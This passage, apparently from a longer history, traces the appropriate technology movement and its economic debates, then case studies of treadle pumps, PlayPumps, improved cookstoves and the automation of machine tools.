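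Amartya Sen argued in *Choice of Techniques* (1960) that a labor-intensive method may produce more now but leave less to invest, because workers spend most of their wages. Suppose a planner has £1,000, which will buy either ten workplaces at £100 each or one at £1,000. Each workplace employs one person, who earns £25 a year and spends it all. A cheap workplace produces £30 worth of goods a year and the expensive one £200. The ten cheap workplaces together produce £300, but after wages they leave only £50 to reinvest, against £175 from the expensive one. If the planner reinvests all of this in the same technique, the labor-intensive industry grows by 5 percent a year and the capital-intensive one by 17.5 percent. The capital-intensive industry produces more after four years and employs more people after 21.

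So the better choice in this example depends on how much a government values jobs and output now compared with jobs in 20 years, and on whether it can fund investment another way, such as through taxes, and still employ the ten people.

Nicholas Kaldor, a Cambridge economist who had worked with Schumacher during the war, doubted that the cheap workplaces would produce more even in the short term. He argued that a tenfold increase in capital per worker might raise output per worker twentyfold. In the example, the £1,000 workplace would then produce £600 a year, twice as much as the ten cheap ones together. Leonard recounts that Kaldor led the attack when Schumacher presented his idea at a Cambridge conference on development in 1964, accusing him of wasting capital and promoting goods that could not compete. Many of the Indian and African delegates were also dismissive and asked for the most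 advanced technology available.

Schumacher replied that Kaldor was treating a machine's output as a fixed technical fact. In poor regions, modern equipment often stood idle for lack of raw materials, transport or customers, and a factory that runs at less than half capacity loses all of Kaldor's twofold advantage. Schumacher also pointed out that an unemployed person produces nothing, so even a badly equipped worker adds something to output. Neither point answers Sen, who could accept both and still worry about how much was left to invest.

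Kaldor's daughter, the Oxford economist Frances Stewart, became one of the movement's most careful defenders. In *Technology and Underdevelopment* (1977), she argued that poor countries choose from a list of techniques that rich countries have developed for their own incomes and labor shortages. These techniques are tied to particular products, so a poor country may get an expensive, high-quality good when most of its people need a cheap one. The movement's annotated reading list, *Background Reading*, recommended her book for the "hard economic basis" of appropriate technology.

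Ten years later, Stewart, in *Macro-Policies for Appropriate Technology in Developing Countries*, compared two definitions of appropriate technology that people in this debate often confused. Welfare economists call a technology appropriate if it makes the best use of a country's resources, so a large, polluting, capital-intensive plant can qualify. Most groups in the movement instead used a list of characteristics, such as small scale, low capital cost, local materials and simple products. A technology can have all of these and still be a poor choice because it produces too little. Stewart kept the list as a guide for engineers but said it needed a separate check on efficiency.

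### Organizations and catalogs

Discussions between Schumacher, his coal board assistant George McRobie and Julia Porter of the African Development Trust brought together about 20 volunteers, who formed the Intermediate Technology Development Group (ITDG) in London. Accounts date its founding to 1965 or 1966. The group could not afford to pay Schumacher, who stayed at the coal board until 1970.

After a year's preparation, ITDG published a catalog called *Tools for Progress*. According to Leonard, it included a rice huller, a hand-powered loom for making mats, and the Unibar, an animal-drawn tool that could serve as a plow, harrow or hoe. It also advertised artificial fertilizers and greenhouse smoke bombs containing pesticides such as DDT, and it named a British supplier for each illustrated item. Schumacher had complained that poor countries got most of their technical advice from exporters'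 machinery catalogs, but his own group had produced another such catalog, with cheaper machinery. A village that ordered from it still had to find the money, import the tool and repair it. The catalog drew inquiries from several countries, and from 1968 ITDG set up panels of volunteer experts on building, water supply, agriculture and other subjects to answer them.

ITDG also developed its own equipment. According to Greene's *An Introduction to AT* (1978), one of Schumacher's favorite examples was a machine that made egg cartons in fairly small numbers. The machines already on sale made many times more cartons than most rural areas could use. The designers reduced the scale of production, which can matter as much as the cost per workplace when roads are bad and the market is small.

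*Small is Beautiful* had sold more than 300,000 copies by March 1977, as MPR (1977), a Minnesota radio network, reported when it broadcast one of Schumacher's lectures. That year he toured the United States and met President Carter. Government support grew quickly. Greene, a journalist who followed the movement, listed the main bodies in 1978:

- The National Center for Appropriate Technology, in Butte, Montana, came under the federal Community Services Administration.
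- Appropriate Technology International, a nonprofit organization, received its money from the US Agency for International Development and worked in poor countries.
- The Department of Energy ran a program of grants for appropriate technology.
- California had its own Office of Appropriate Technology, which Governor Jerry Brown had created.

A directory funded by the National Science Foundation listed about 200 projects and organizations in the United States and 70 abroad. These figures don't measure how many people used the tools.

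The intended beneficiaries changed as the idea moved to rich countries. Schumacher had wanted to help unemployed villagers. The American groups were more interested in pollution, energy shortages and independence from large institutions. The New Alchemy Institute on Cape Cod, for example, designed buildings called arks to provide a family's food, energy and shelter for no more than the price of a new home. *The Whale and the Reactor*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner, describes a 1978 fair in Boston where at least a dozen exhibitors offered wood-burning stoves, alongside racing bicycles and hot tubs for young professionals. The previous year, the luxury department store Neiman-Marcus had advertised "His and Her Urban Windmills" at $16,000 each. Many of the fair's visitors and the store's customers were already among those who benefited most from modern industry.

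### The end of official support

Winner dates the end of the American movement "almost to the hour and minute" to the evening of November 4, 1980, when it became clear that Ronald Reagan had won the presidency. The new government wanted to leave energy decisions to markets, and the movement lost its audience in Washington. California closed its office as soon as a Republican governor took over. The center in Butte continued, but with less money and few results. A reviewer in The New Atlantis calls Winner's precise date "ludicrous", and Winner concedes that the movement did not rely solely on government sponsorship.

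An essay in *Semantron 25* (2025), which cites a 1993 article by the historian Carroll Pursell, dates the movement's end to around 1985. It emphasizes the longer-running problem that large-scale industry had become so important to the American economy that it kept receiving government subsidies and investment even while the new offices were open. The election explains why some of those offices closed, but not why few people had adopted the tools before 1980 or why factories in Kenya and Tanzania chose other machines.

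### Tools without buyers

Paul Polak, who founded a nonprofit that sells cheap irrigation pumps, thought the movement failed because its designers did not start with a price. Polak (2010), in *The Death of Appropriate Technology I*, recalls meeting an engineer who was designing a tool carrier for African farmers that could work as a plow, a cultivator or a cart. Polak asked what it would cost, and the engineer had no idea. The carrier turned out to be far too expensive for small farmers, and the project, which depended on donors to subsidize distribution, collapsed after costing millions of dollars. As far as Polak knew, only a handful of the movement's tools had ever reached more than 10,000 people.

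That last figure is only Polak's impression, and he had his own approach to promote, but other evidence supports him. Winner, who had no product to promote, found that few of the American inventions worked very well. Visitors to demonstration sites would hear that the windmill was under repair and that the solar collector should be running next week. Research groups seldom took a device through the long process of testing, correction and distribution that a commercial product needs. Polak's organization had meanwhile sold more than 2.5 million foot-operated pumps at about $25 each, including the well, which suggests that poor farmers would buy a simple tool at the right price.

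Some farmers wanted different technology from what the movement promoted. Varma notes in *E. F. Schumacher* that Indian peasants, including followers of Gandhi, were trying hard to acquire powered machinery, chemical fertilizer and high-yielding seeds. Even a cheap, well-made tool may seem second best to its intended user.

Polak's explanation works best for things households buy for themselves. In many poor countries, however, state enterprises made a large share of all investment, often half or more. Their managers did not have to consider whether a small farmer could afford a machine, so better marketing to farmers would have done little to change what the managers bought.

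### Lower productivity

Eckaus returned to the subject in 1987 with *Appropriate Technology: The Movement Has Only a Few Clothes On*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, and Stewart replied in the same journal. Eckaus argued that labor-intensive methods are often less productive, so a poor country that adopts them gives up output it badly needs. If he was right, managers who ignored the movement's tools may have made a sensible choice.

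Evidence Stewart collected the same year supports part of this view. In one study in her book, Raphael Kaplinsky compares large sugar factories, which boil cane juice in vacuum pans, with small rural plants, which boil it in open pans. The open-pan plants create far more jobs, but the comparison depended heavily on their efficiency, which recent innovations had greatly improved. The earlier gap therefore existed partly because engineers had spent much less effort on the small plants, and path dependence made the large ones look naturally superior.

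Product quality also affects the comparison. Open-pan sugar was cheaper and of lower quality, and poorer consumers in India bought it while richer ones paid more for refined sugar. A study that values both sugars at the price rich customers pay makes the small plants look worse than they are for the people who buy their sugar.

Eckaus's explanation fails where firms turned down the more efficient option. Jeffrey James, who studied state enterprises in Kenya and Tanzania for Stewart's book, found several cases in which an enterprise went ahead with a large, capital-intensive plant even though people had questioned the choice and suggested an alternative. Some of the rejected plants used more labor and were also more efficient. James concluded that further research on small-scale techniques would not have changed these decisions. Lower productivity can therefore justify the failure of some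 tools, but it cannot explain the general preference for large machines.

### Cheap capital and large projects

Governments and aid agencies often made capital cheaper for large firms than it was for the country as a whole. Suppose a sugar maker can produce the same amount by buying £10,000 worth of machinery and hiring 5 workers, or by buying £2,000 worth and hiring 25. Each worker earns £50 a year. If capital costs 15 percent a year, the machine-heavy plant costs £1,750 a year to run and the labor-heavy one £1,550. A subsidized loan at 5 percent reduces these costs to £750 and £1,350. The firm now chooses the machines and hires 20 fewer people, even though neither design has changed.

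Stewart and her contributors found many policies of this kind. Kenya let vacuum-pan factories write off depreciation, and both the government and aid agencies supplied them with plentiful cheap capital. In the Philippines, a joint program with the World Bank offered subsidized credit for tractors, which displaced workers and added little to output. Banks in Bangladesh were reluctant to handle small loans, so a project selling hand pumps on credit had disappointing sales.

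Interest rates were only part of the problem. Donors often paid only for imported equipment, which favored projects that used a lot of it. Officials also had to spend their budgets on time, and one big project took less work to supervise than many small ones. When Tanzania considered how to expand its sugar industry, officials had to choose between 5 vacuum-pan factories and 200 open-pan plants. They rejected the open-pan plants because these would have taken too much administration and delayed the increase in output. James found that managers of state enterprises wanted to start as many new projects as possible. Foreign finance was the quickest way to do this, and it usually came with machinery from the country that provided it.

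In Taiwan and South Korea in the 1960s, wages and interest rates were closer to the real scarcity of labor and capital, incomes were more equal, and firms had to compete in export markets. Local firms responded by adapting imported machines to use less capital per worker. Latin American firms in the 1970s, by contrast, had cheap credit and sold to richer customers. Their engineers mostly adapted machines to use more capital per worker, though they did make more use of local materials and fuels. The comparison fits the theory of directed technical change, but the two regions differed in many other ways.

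These studies explain more cases than Polak's or Eckaus's arguments do. Still, Appropriate Technology International paid for them, and Stewart set out to test whether government policy was responsible. Seven case studies cannot show how often a country would have chosen differently at other prices. Cheap capital also explains little about American windmills that were always being repaired.

### A change of tools for a change of power

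Winner blames the movement's theory of social change, which he compares to the American belief that people will flock to whoever builds a better mousetrap. Appropriate technologists expected that a working solar house or windmill would inspire neighbors to build their own, until the country no longer needed nuclear power plants. They paid little attention to who controlled investment or why industries had chosen large systems. In Winner's account, activists had turned to roof gardens and solar collectors partly because political protest had become dangerous and disappointing.

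The Kenyan sugar industry supports Winner's point about power. Large factories there benefited foreign machinery suppliers, foreign management firms, aid agencies and large farmers, many of whom were absentee landlords with government positions. Small farmers, the rural unemployed and local machine makers would have gained from small plants, but they had little political influence. In India, small farmers and small machinery makers formed a larger and stronger group, and local firms produced the large factories' equipment. Stewart suggests that this difference in power may explain why open-pan plants were much more common in India. Both countries faced a similar technical choice, so the design alone could not have decided who gained.

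Small size did not guarantee fairer results, even when people adopted the technology. Willoughby's *Technology Choice* (1990) reports research by A. K. N. Reddy and his colleagues in Bangalore on biogas digesters, tanks that turn animal dung into fuel. Where landlords still dominated the village, smaller digesters widened the gap between landowners and poor peasants. The poor would have gained most from larger digesters that groups of peasants owned and ran together.

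Winner's criticism is less fair to the movement as a whole. Schumacher knew that institutions favored large projects, and he wrote that the way governments gave aid had "an insurmountable bias" toward them. But his main remedy was to spread knowledge of the alternatives and win over officials and the public, which would not have removed the landlords from the Kenyan government. Greene found that activists were already asking in 1978 whether small technologies could spread before powerful institutions changed. Willoughby argues that many political critics treated the movement as if it cared only about devices, although its members also had social and ethical aims. By the 1980s, one of the movement's organizations was paying Stewart and her colleagues to study which groups had an interest in large machines.

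Powerful groups gained from subsidized loans and had a reason to defend them, so a government could not change prices without a political fight. Engineers at ITDG could improve the open-pan plant, and their improvements helped, but they could not change the terms on which its competitors borrowed.

### What lasted

ITDG changed its name to Practical Action, and Polak described it in 2010 as still going strong, thanks partly to donations from admirers of *Small is Beautiful*. ITDG's German and Dutch counterparts had shut down, and Appropriate Technology International had lost its funding from Congress and continued under another name on a much smaller scale. Polak saw the movement's successors in university courses such as D-Lab at MIT and Design for Extreme Affordability at Stanford. He wanted designers to begin with what poor customers could pay.

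Writers also revised the idea that appropriate means small. Willoughby compares a technology to a species that must fit its ecological niche. The niche includes local materials, climate, politics, ownership, skills and beliefs, and it changes over time, so a tool that suits one village may not suit the next one or the next generation. This definition allows for the biogas digesters, where the larger design was better for the poor. It is harder to use than Schumacher's £100, because someone has to study each place and decide whose needs count. The World Bank's recent case for "small AI" in poor countries raises a similar question about fit.

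Economists have put part of Schumacher's complaint into models of directed technical change. Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti, in *Productivity Differences* (2001), assume that inventors in rich countries design machines for the skilled workers who are common there. In their model, poor countries can copy the machines for free but still produce less with them, because fewer of their workers have the skills the machines require.

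## Pumps and stoves designed for poor households

As the appropriate technology movement faded, engineers and charities kept designing equipment for poor households, and researchers studied how some of it worked in use. The treadle pump is a foot-operated pump that irrigates small farms, and the PlayPump is a merry-go-round that pumps drinking water. Improved cookstoves burn wood in a closed chamber to keep smoke away from the cook. Farmers bought treadle pumps themselves, while donors paid for PlayPumps and covered nearly the whole cost of the stoves in the best-known trial.

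### The treadle pump

A person using a treadle pump stands on two long levers and walks in place. The levers work two pistons, so that one cylinder draws water from the ground while the other pushes it into a ditch. *Pedaling out of Poverty*, a 2000 study by Shah, Alam and colleagues for the International Water Management Institute, reports that the pump delivers about a liter a second from a depth of three meters. At five meters, a comfortable pace yields only about a third as much. The design therefore suits places with shallow groundwater, such as Bangladesh, eastern India and the plains of southern Nepal.

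The cheapest bamboo model cost about $12, and a metal or concrete one cost $25 to $35 with its well. The smallest diesel pump usually sold in eastern India cost about $500 with a well, and its owner needed at least two hectares to earn that back. Small farms in the region averaged less than one hectare.

International Development Enterprises (IDE), the nonprofit Polak founded, began promoting the pump in Bangladesh in the mid-1980s. Private workshops soon copied it. By 2000 Bangladesh had 84 manufacturers, 962 dealers and 2,420 mechanics who installed and repaired the pumps. IDE claimed sales of 1.3 million, but that figure does not come from a census. Shah and colleagues thought sales of more than a million were plausible, with perhaps 700,000 to 800,000 pumps still in use.

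IDE soon lost control of this market. It had set a high quality standard for its dealers, and their sales fell by more than 40 percent between 1988 and 1990 while cheaper competitors' sales more than tripled. IDE then offered three grades of pump and recovered. A 1993 survey found that over half of the pumps sold in Bangladesh cost $3 or less, probably not including the well. In India, IDE fixed prices, margins and quality through a single brand. India and Nepal together had bought only about 200,000 pumps by 2000, although their potential market was far larger. IDE started later there than in Bangladesh, so its pricing may not explain the whole difference.

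Shah and colleagues surveyed about 2,400 households in 1998 to find out who gained. Of these, 300 had bought treadle pumps. The buyers typically chose one small plot, watered and fertilized it heavily, and grew vegetables, potatoes or high-yielding winter rice. In eastern Uttar Pradesh and north Bihar they harvested 16 to 17 tonnes of potatoes per hectare, 60 to 70 percent more than farmers with diesel pumps.

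Shah and colleagues put the average gain at about $100 a year per household and called this conservative. They inferred it from yields and average prices, did not count family labor as a cost, and had support from IDE for the study. In Nepal, the Human Resource Development Center asked 100 buyers to recall their farm budgets before and after the purchase. About 40 percent had gained roughly $70 a year or less, another 40 percent between $70 and $110, and the rest more. On those figures, $100 is a fair estimate for a typical buyer and not a cautious one. It is still a large return on a $25 pump. Orr, Islam and Barnes (1991), in *The treadle pump*, studied 151 buyers in Bangladesh, and Shah and colleagues report that 93 percent of them recovered the cost in one season. (Barnes invented the pump, by Shah and colleagues' account.)

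Much of the gain was payment for hard work. Abdul Rahim, a successful farmer in Bangladesh, expected to earn $1,600 from eggplants on an eighth of a hectare and to spend $350 on inputs. Two men took turns pedaling the pump for 10 to 12 hours a day over six or seven months, and the crop took about 400 days of labor, so the return after inputs was about $3 per day of labor. Other farmers lost money. In one north Bengal village, many new pump owners planted tomatoes and cabbages at once, and the price of cabbage fell so low that they fed their cabbages to their livestock.

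### Did the treadle pump choose its own users?

Shah and colleagues say that the treadle pump "self-selects the poor", meaning that better-off farmers choose not to use it, without anyone checking their income. The price of water helps to explain why. Farmers without a pump could buy water from a neighbor with a diesel pump, which delivered 19 cubic meters an hour for about $0.90. A treadle pump at its best depth delivers about 4 cubic meters an hour, so pumping the same amount takes nearly five hours and saves about 19 cents an hour. The pump is worth using for people who cannot earn that much elsewhere, and better-off farmers usually can. The Los Angeles Times (1995) reported that most small farmers in Bangladesh could not afford to buy water from wealthier farmers' wells.

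A treadle pump can irrigate only about 0.28 hectares. That is a third of a 0.8-hectare farm but a sixth of a 1.7-hectare one, so the same gain matters less to a larger farmer. Shah and colleagues did not break down income gains by farm size, but in one of their surveys, in eastern Uttar Pradesh, treadle pump owners farmed 0.8 hectares on average, farmers who bought water 0.7, and diesel pump owners 1.7. The first buyers were therefore poorer than diesel pump owners but slightly better off than many of their neighbors, perhaps because they were better able to take a risk.

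The treadle pump seems to have reached poorer farmers after better-off ones. In a Bangladeshi village that had used it for over ten years, many early buyers had switched to diesel pumps or bought water, and the remaining owners had less land than other farmers. In a village where the pump was new, its owners had more land than farmers without any pump. Two villages are weak evidence of a general pattern. Some better-off farmers also kept buying the pump, since some diesel pump owners in India bought one for their vegetables. Nearly a quarter of the surveyed households had no land, so a pump for fields could not help them directly.

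### The PlayPump

The PlayPump is a merry-go-round that pumps water from a borehole as children spin it. The water goes into a 2,500-liter tank, which feeds a tap. Trevor Field, a South African who had worked in advertising, licensed the idea in 1994. According to Stanford Biodesign, he wanted to help the women and girls who spent hours fetching water. He planned to pay for repairs by selling advertisements on the sides of the tank.

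UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump® Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) put the price at about $14,000, up from $6,500 two years earlier. The same money would have paid for several wells or boreholes with ordinary handpumps. Villagers received the PlayPump free, so its price did not discourage them, but they had little say in the choice. In 2006 US First Lady Laura Bush announced $16.4 million for the project. According to the FRONTLINE/World television report *Troubled Water*, $10 million of this came from the US government and $5 million from the foundation of Steve Case, who founded America Online. The promoters aimed to raise more than $60 million and install 4,000 pumps by 2010 to serve up to 10 million people.

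That plan allowed one pump for every 2,500 people. If each person needs 15 liters a day, the pump has to deliver 37,500 liters a day. At the advertised maximum of 1,400 liters an hour, children would have to spin it for about 27 hours a day. NYU Development Research Institute's *Troubled Water* (2010) quotes that figure from a commentary in the Guardian. The pump could be much slower in practice. People in Mozambique told UNICEF that filling the tank took about four hours, and at that rate 2,500 people would need 60 hours of spinning a day.

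A school has more children to spin the wheel and needs less water. If 350 pupils use five liters each, they need 1,750 liters, which takes an hour and a quarter to pump at the advertised rate and just under three hours at the rate in Mozambique. UN News' *Carousels will pump drinking water in Mozambique through new UN project* (2005) described an earlier plan closer to this scale, with 60 pumps for 40,000 schoolchildren, or about 670 per pump.

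UNICEF's inspectors visited South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia in 2007. They judged the PlayPump robust and found that it broke down less often than common handpumps. They mainly criticized how its promoters chose sites and organized repairs. In Zambia, users at 63 percent of the sites preferred the handpump that the PlayPump had replaced, and at the same share of sites nobody knew whom to call about a breakdown. Three-quarters of the tanks carried no advertisements. These percentages are all close to multiples of one-eighth, which suggests that the inspectors saw only about eight sites in Zambia. Results were better in Mozambique, where about 60 percent of the communities reported prompt repairs.

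Later reports from Mozambique were worse. A government inspection of 100 PlayPumps found no stored water at any of them, according to FRONTLINE/World's *Reporter's Interview* with Amy Costello, who had publicized the pump in 2005. Some pumps had been out of order for up to 17 months. Of about 40 that Save the Children had helped install, 13 still worked. Women, whom Field had meant to help, often had to turn the wheel themselves, and women in Zambia told UNICEF that they disliked it. At one Zambian site, adults paid children to play.

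Field blamed Save the Children for choosing unsuitable sites and said that pumps in Lesotho and Malawi worked well. He also conceded that putting PlayPumps in villages instead of at schools had been a mistake. One of his funders, which installs the pumps only in schools with at least 350 pupils, reported good results at more than 615 sites, though this is the funder's own account. The American campaign ended in 2009, and the villages that had worked with Save the Children got handpumps again. UNICEF's study relied on interviews and checks of the equipment, so it cannot show how much time the working pumps saved or how much illness they prevented.

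### A cleaner stove in Odisha

Researchers measured the effects of cookstoves much more carefully. In *Up in Smoke* (2016), Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone followed 2,575 households in 44 villages in the Indian state of Odisha. The stove was made largely of mud and had an enclosed fire, a chimney and openings for two pots. In laboratory tests it used less wood and let less smoke into the room than a traditional stove. To get these benefits at home, a family had to clear the chimney, repair cracks and cover the second opening when it was not in use.

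Each stove cost about $12.50. Gram Vikas, a respected local charity, paid most of this, and households contributed mud, labor and about $0.75. A public lottery decided which third of the households in each village got stoves first. Another third got them about two years later, and the rest at the end. Because the order was random, the researchers could compare winners with households still waiting. They measured smoke exposure by the carbon monoxide in people's breath, which averaged 7.1 parts per million among cooks in the waiting households.

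| Year after stoves were built | Difference in share owning the new stove (percentage points) | Extra meals a week on a clean stove in good condition | Change in cooks' carbon monoxide (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 3.5 | −0.53 |
| 2 | 67 | 3.6 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 44 | 1.8 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 72 | 4.0 | +0.10 |

Carbon monoxide fell 7.5 percent in the first year. This was the only statistically significant fall, and only by a lenient standard. Hanna and colleagues found no improvement in lung function, coughs, infant mortality or other measures of health, and no fall in wood use. Families cooked about 14 meals a week, most of them still on their old stoves.

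The researchers attribute the lost benefit to poor upkeep and irregular use. About three-quarters of the first winners reported a crack in their stove at some point. Only about 60 percent of those whose stove was in good condition said they used it properly. Among households without a new stove, 7 percent gave lack of interest as the reason in the first year, and 26 percent did in the fourth.

The fourth-year results complicate this explanation. By then Gram Vikas had repaired and rebuilt many stoves, and families used them more than in the first year, but measured smoke exposure did not fall. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a drop of about 0.75 to a rise of about 0.95, so a benefit as large as the first year's remains possible, though repair alone did not clearly restore it.

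Sturdier stoves with regular maintenance reduced smoke much more. In a Guatemalan trial reviewed by Hanna and colleagues, fieldworkers checked stoves costing $100 to $150 every week and arranged free repairs. Women's exposure to carbon monoxide fell by about 60 percent and children's by about 50 percent. The evidence on health was mixed, and doctors did not diagnose significantly fewer cases of pneumonia. In Senegal, Bensch and Peters gave stoves to some of 227 households, and after a year the recipients cooked 71 percent of their meals on them and reported better health. Trials in Mexico and Ghana found that only about half of the recipients still used their stoves regularly, or that only about half of the stoves were still in regular use. Better equipment can therefore change the result, but weekly visits like those in Guatemala would be hard to afford for millions of homes.

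### Upkeep, credit and the price of diesel

The Odisha stove reached poor people. Households from disadvantaged groups and those with less educated heads were more likely to accept one. But they gained little from maintaining it. The extra repairs took only about half an hour a year, too little to explain why so many families lost interest. The stove saved neither wood nor cooking time, so its main promised benefit was better health, and other studies had found that poor households would pay little for that.

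PlayPump users had a much stronger reason to want repairs, but they depended on a company in South Africa to send someone. Treadle pumps broke down too. At one site in north Bengal in 1995, inspectors found only one of nine test pumps working. But the owner of a broken treadle pump loses income during the growing season, and in Bangladesh local mechanics made a living from fixing the pumps.

Credit is most useful when a device earns enough to repay the loan. A farmer who lacks $25 for a treadle pump but can recover it in one season could benefit from a loan. A loan for the Odisha stove would have left the family with a debt and the same fuel costs. Loans for a competing device can also undo a design's selection of poor users. Indian states offered diesel pumps at 25 to 40 percent below the market price, with loans, and Shah and colleagues think this was a major reason for weak treadle pump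 sales in eastern Uttar Pradesh, where the diesel scheme worked well.

Higher fuel prices, by contrast, favor the treadle pump. When diesel prices rose by 35 percent in India in 1999, Shah and colleagues expected the price of bought water to rise by about 60 percent. That would raise the return to pedaling from about 19 cents an hour to about 30 cents, and make the pump worthwhile for farmers who had been better off buying water.

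## Machine tools and newspaper systems designed around skilled workers

Farmers who buy a treadle pump usually work it themselves, but factory and newspaper workers use machines that their employers buy. Since 1945, engineers and trade unions have tried several times to automate skilled work while keeping the workers in charge. The best-documented case involves machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and drills, which cut metal into parts.

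### Two ways to automate a lathe

A machinist who makes a part by hand reads the drawing, decides on the order of the cuts, and moves the cutting tool with wheels and levers. To automate this work, engineers needed motors that would move the tool precisely and a tape to carry the instructions. The gun controls of the Second World War had largely solved the problem of moving the tool. In *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979), the historian David Noble describes two ways of putting the instructions on tape.

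In *record-playback*, which General Electric (GE) and a few smaller firms developed in 1946 and 1947, a machinist made the first part while a recorder stored the machine's movements on magnetic tape, so that the machine could repeat them. In *numerical control*, a programmer in an office worked out the tool's path from the drawing, broke it into hundreds or thousands of small moves, and coded these as numbers on a tape. John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, sold this idea to the US Air Force in 1949. MIT demonstrated the first numerically controlled milling machine in 1952.

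Record-playback and numerical control both save labor. If a part takes an hour to cut and a customer wants 100 of them, record-playback needs a skilled machinist for about one hour, and a lower-paid operator can load the machine for the rest. One GE manager called the system a multiplier for the few outstanding machinists. But each new part needed a recording, so machinists would have kept the job of deciding how to cut it. With numerical control, that job could move to the office.

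### Why numerical control won

The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, by Noble's count. In 1955 it switched its orders for stockpiled machine tools to numerically controlled models. It also paid to install and maintain more than 100 of these machines in its contractors' factories and to train the contractors to use them. Drawn by this money, toolmakers increased their research spending eightfold between 1951 and 1957. Since the government covered the cost, they had little reason to design cheap machines.

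The Air Force also pushed its contractors to use one programming language, APT, which could describe very complex parts but needed a large computer and mathematically trained programmers. Noble argues that this held back simpler languages for a decade and kept smaller firms out of military work.

The strongest objection to Noble is that aircraft parts needed computed tool paths. To cut a curved wing section or turbine blade, a machine may have to move the tool in three directions and tilt it in two more, all at once. Nobody can turn five handwheels at exactly matching speeds, so there is no manual cut to record. A machine could instead trace a solid template and record that movement, but someone had to make the template first, and Parsons had turned to computers because accurate templates were so hard to make. Noble concedes that record-playback could not handle four- and five-axis work.

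But most parts were much simpler. The engineer David Gossard estimated in the late 1960s that most machining outside the aerospace industry needed far less than five-axis control. Even within the Air Force, one specialist thought record-playback was better for many jobs. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, describes how Thomas Edwards, who monitored the MIT project in 1951, argued that recording movements would be much cheaper than computing them. He proposed a small office machine on which a person could make the tapes without tying up a production machine. Edwards had little influence against MIT, which wanted uses for its digital computer and already had the Air Force's support.

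Noble's third explanation is that managers wanted control over the work. GE began its project soon after a bitter strike in 1946, in which machinists led the union at its Schenectady plant. Visitors to a demonstration of record-playback complained about how the tapes were made, and one said, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." Earl Troup, a GE engineer who worked on both systems, recalled that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speeds, the number of cuts and output, while numerical control gave that control to management, a change he defended.

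These quotations show that control appealed to some managers and engineers, but not how much it affected sales. Most come from interviews that Noble conducted about 30 years later. The same engineers gave him other reasons for the system's failure: it had some 200 vacuum tubes, it compounded errors from recording and playback, and it was unfinished when GE showed it. GE also marketed it only to toolmakers, so the small workshops that might have liked it never heard of it. Managers were also slow to buy the machines that promised them more control. Noble himself puts numerically controlled machines at under 2 percent of American machine tools in the late 1970s. The Air Force's money and its need for complex parts are enough to explain the choice in the aircraft industry. The wish for control does more to explain why so few firms developed a simpler system for everyone else, which fits the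 model in which firms choose technology partly to weaken workers' bargaining power.

### The office program on the shop floor

Numerical control gave managers less power than they had hoped. Tools wear down, castings vary and programs contain mistakes, so operators had to watch the cut and correct it. Many firms put unskilled workers on the machines, ruined parts, and then went back to skilled workers. The machines had a dial for adjusting the cutting speed, and Noble found shops where every dial stood at 70 or 80 percent because operators were setting their own pace, as machinists had always done. Some managers responded by writing programs at 130 percent of the intended speed, which ran at 91 percent of that speed with the dial at 70 percent. Others locked the dial, and then could not get good parts.

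GE tried a different approach at its aircraft engine plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, where expensive numerically controlled lathes were producing too little. In 1968 it put 21 operators and three group leaders in charge of seven lathes, with no foremen and a 10 percent bonus. From June 1970 the group also took over scheduling and most of the paperwork. Noble reports that output and machine use rose at once and waste fell. The union asked for a permanent pay rate and wanted to extend the arrangement to the rest of the plant. GE refused and ended the program in 1975.

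Some managers who had supported the program thought their colleagues cared more about authority than output. GE said the program had missed its goals, and supervisors had complained of low production and poor discipline. The company had never given the union figures for scrap and idle machines before the trial, so nobody outside GE could check either account. But the lathes stayed the same throughout, and only GE's decisions changed who ran them.

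### Programming at the machine

Japanese toolmakers eventually built the cheap machines that American firms had neglected. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) explains that American machines had costly sensors to check the tool's position, while Japanese machines did not check whether the tool had moved as instructed. The Japanese design was not accurate enough for aircraft but was good enough for most other work. Albert Thomas, an independent American inventor, had promoted a similar design in the 1950s but found no backers. Japan had many small and medium-sized metal firms, and the government encouraged toolmakers to serve them.

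In the mid-1970s, microprocessors replaced the older control circuits, and the machines became known as *computer numerical control* (CNC) machines. Operators could now write or change programs at the machine. This removed the main technical reason for keeping programming in the office, at least for simpler parts. In 1978 Noble compared the Lynn plant with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which made similar products on similar CNC machines. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit programs, and the controls were often locked. At Kongsberg, operators routinely changed the order of cuts or rewrote whole sections. Programmers approved the changes and still wrote most of the programs for the most complex aircraft parts.

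Kongsberg was unusual even in Norway. It had a strong union, and Norwegian law encouraged workers to take part in decisions about working conditions. In *New Technology and Craftsmen's Skills in Great Britain and West Germany*, Sorge, Hartmann and colleagues (1982) suggest that the use of CNC depends on each country's traditions. In a thesis on numerical control, Chiles (1986) reports that German companies used advanced shop-floor skills more than British ones did. Since the same kinds of machine were on sale in both countries, the difference probably came from training and management.

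Firms within one country also differed. Maryellen Kelley surveyed production managers in 21 American industries in 1986 and 1987 for *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization* (1990). Small plants belonging to small firms, the kind of workshop that had been unable to afford APT, were the most likely to let blue-collar workers write programs, even after she allowed for differences in technology and products.

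This weakens Noble's pessimism about numerical control, which he drew largely from aerospace. Kuttner, who ran a tool company in Michigan, debated the book with the journalist James Fallows in the New York Review of Books. Kuttner wrote that aerospace accounted for less than 10 percent of installations and that numerical control was mainly a tool for small workshops. Fallows praised the history but doubted that automation almost inevitably removes workers' skills. In support of Noble, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised the US Congress, visited several firms and found that running a numerically controlled machine was less challenging than running a conventional one.

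Keeping programmers and operators apart may also have cost employers money. In another study, Kelley found that plants used programmable machines most efficiently when production workers did more of the programming, and that unionized plants were more efficient than non-union ones. Better-run plants may be more willing to trust workers with programming, so the programming itself may not explain the result. Still, the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that efficiency required office staff to write every program.

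### Who lost production jobs

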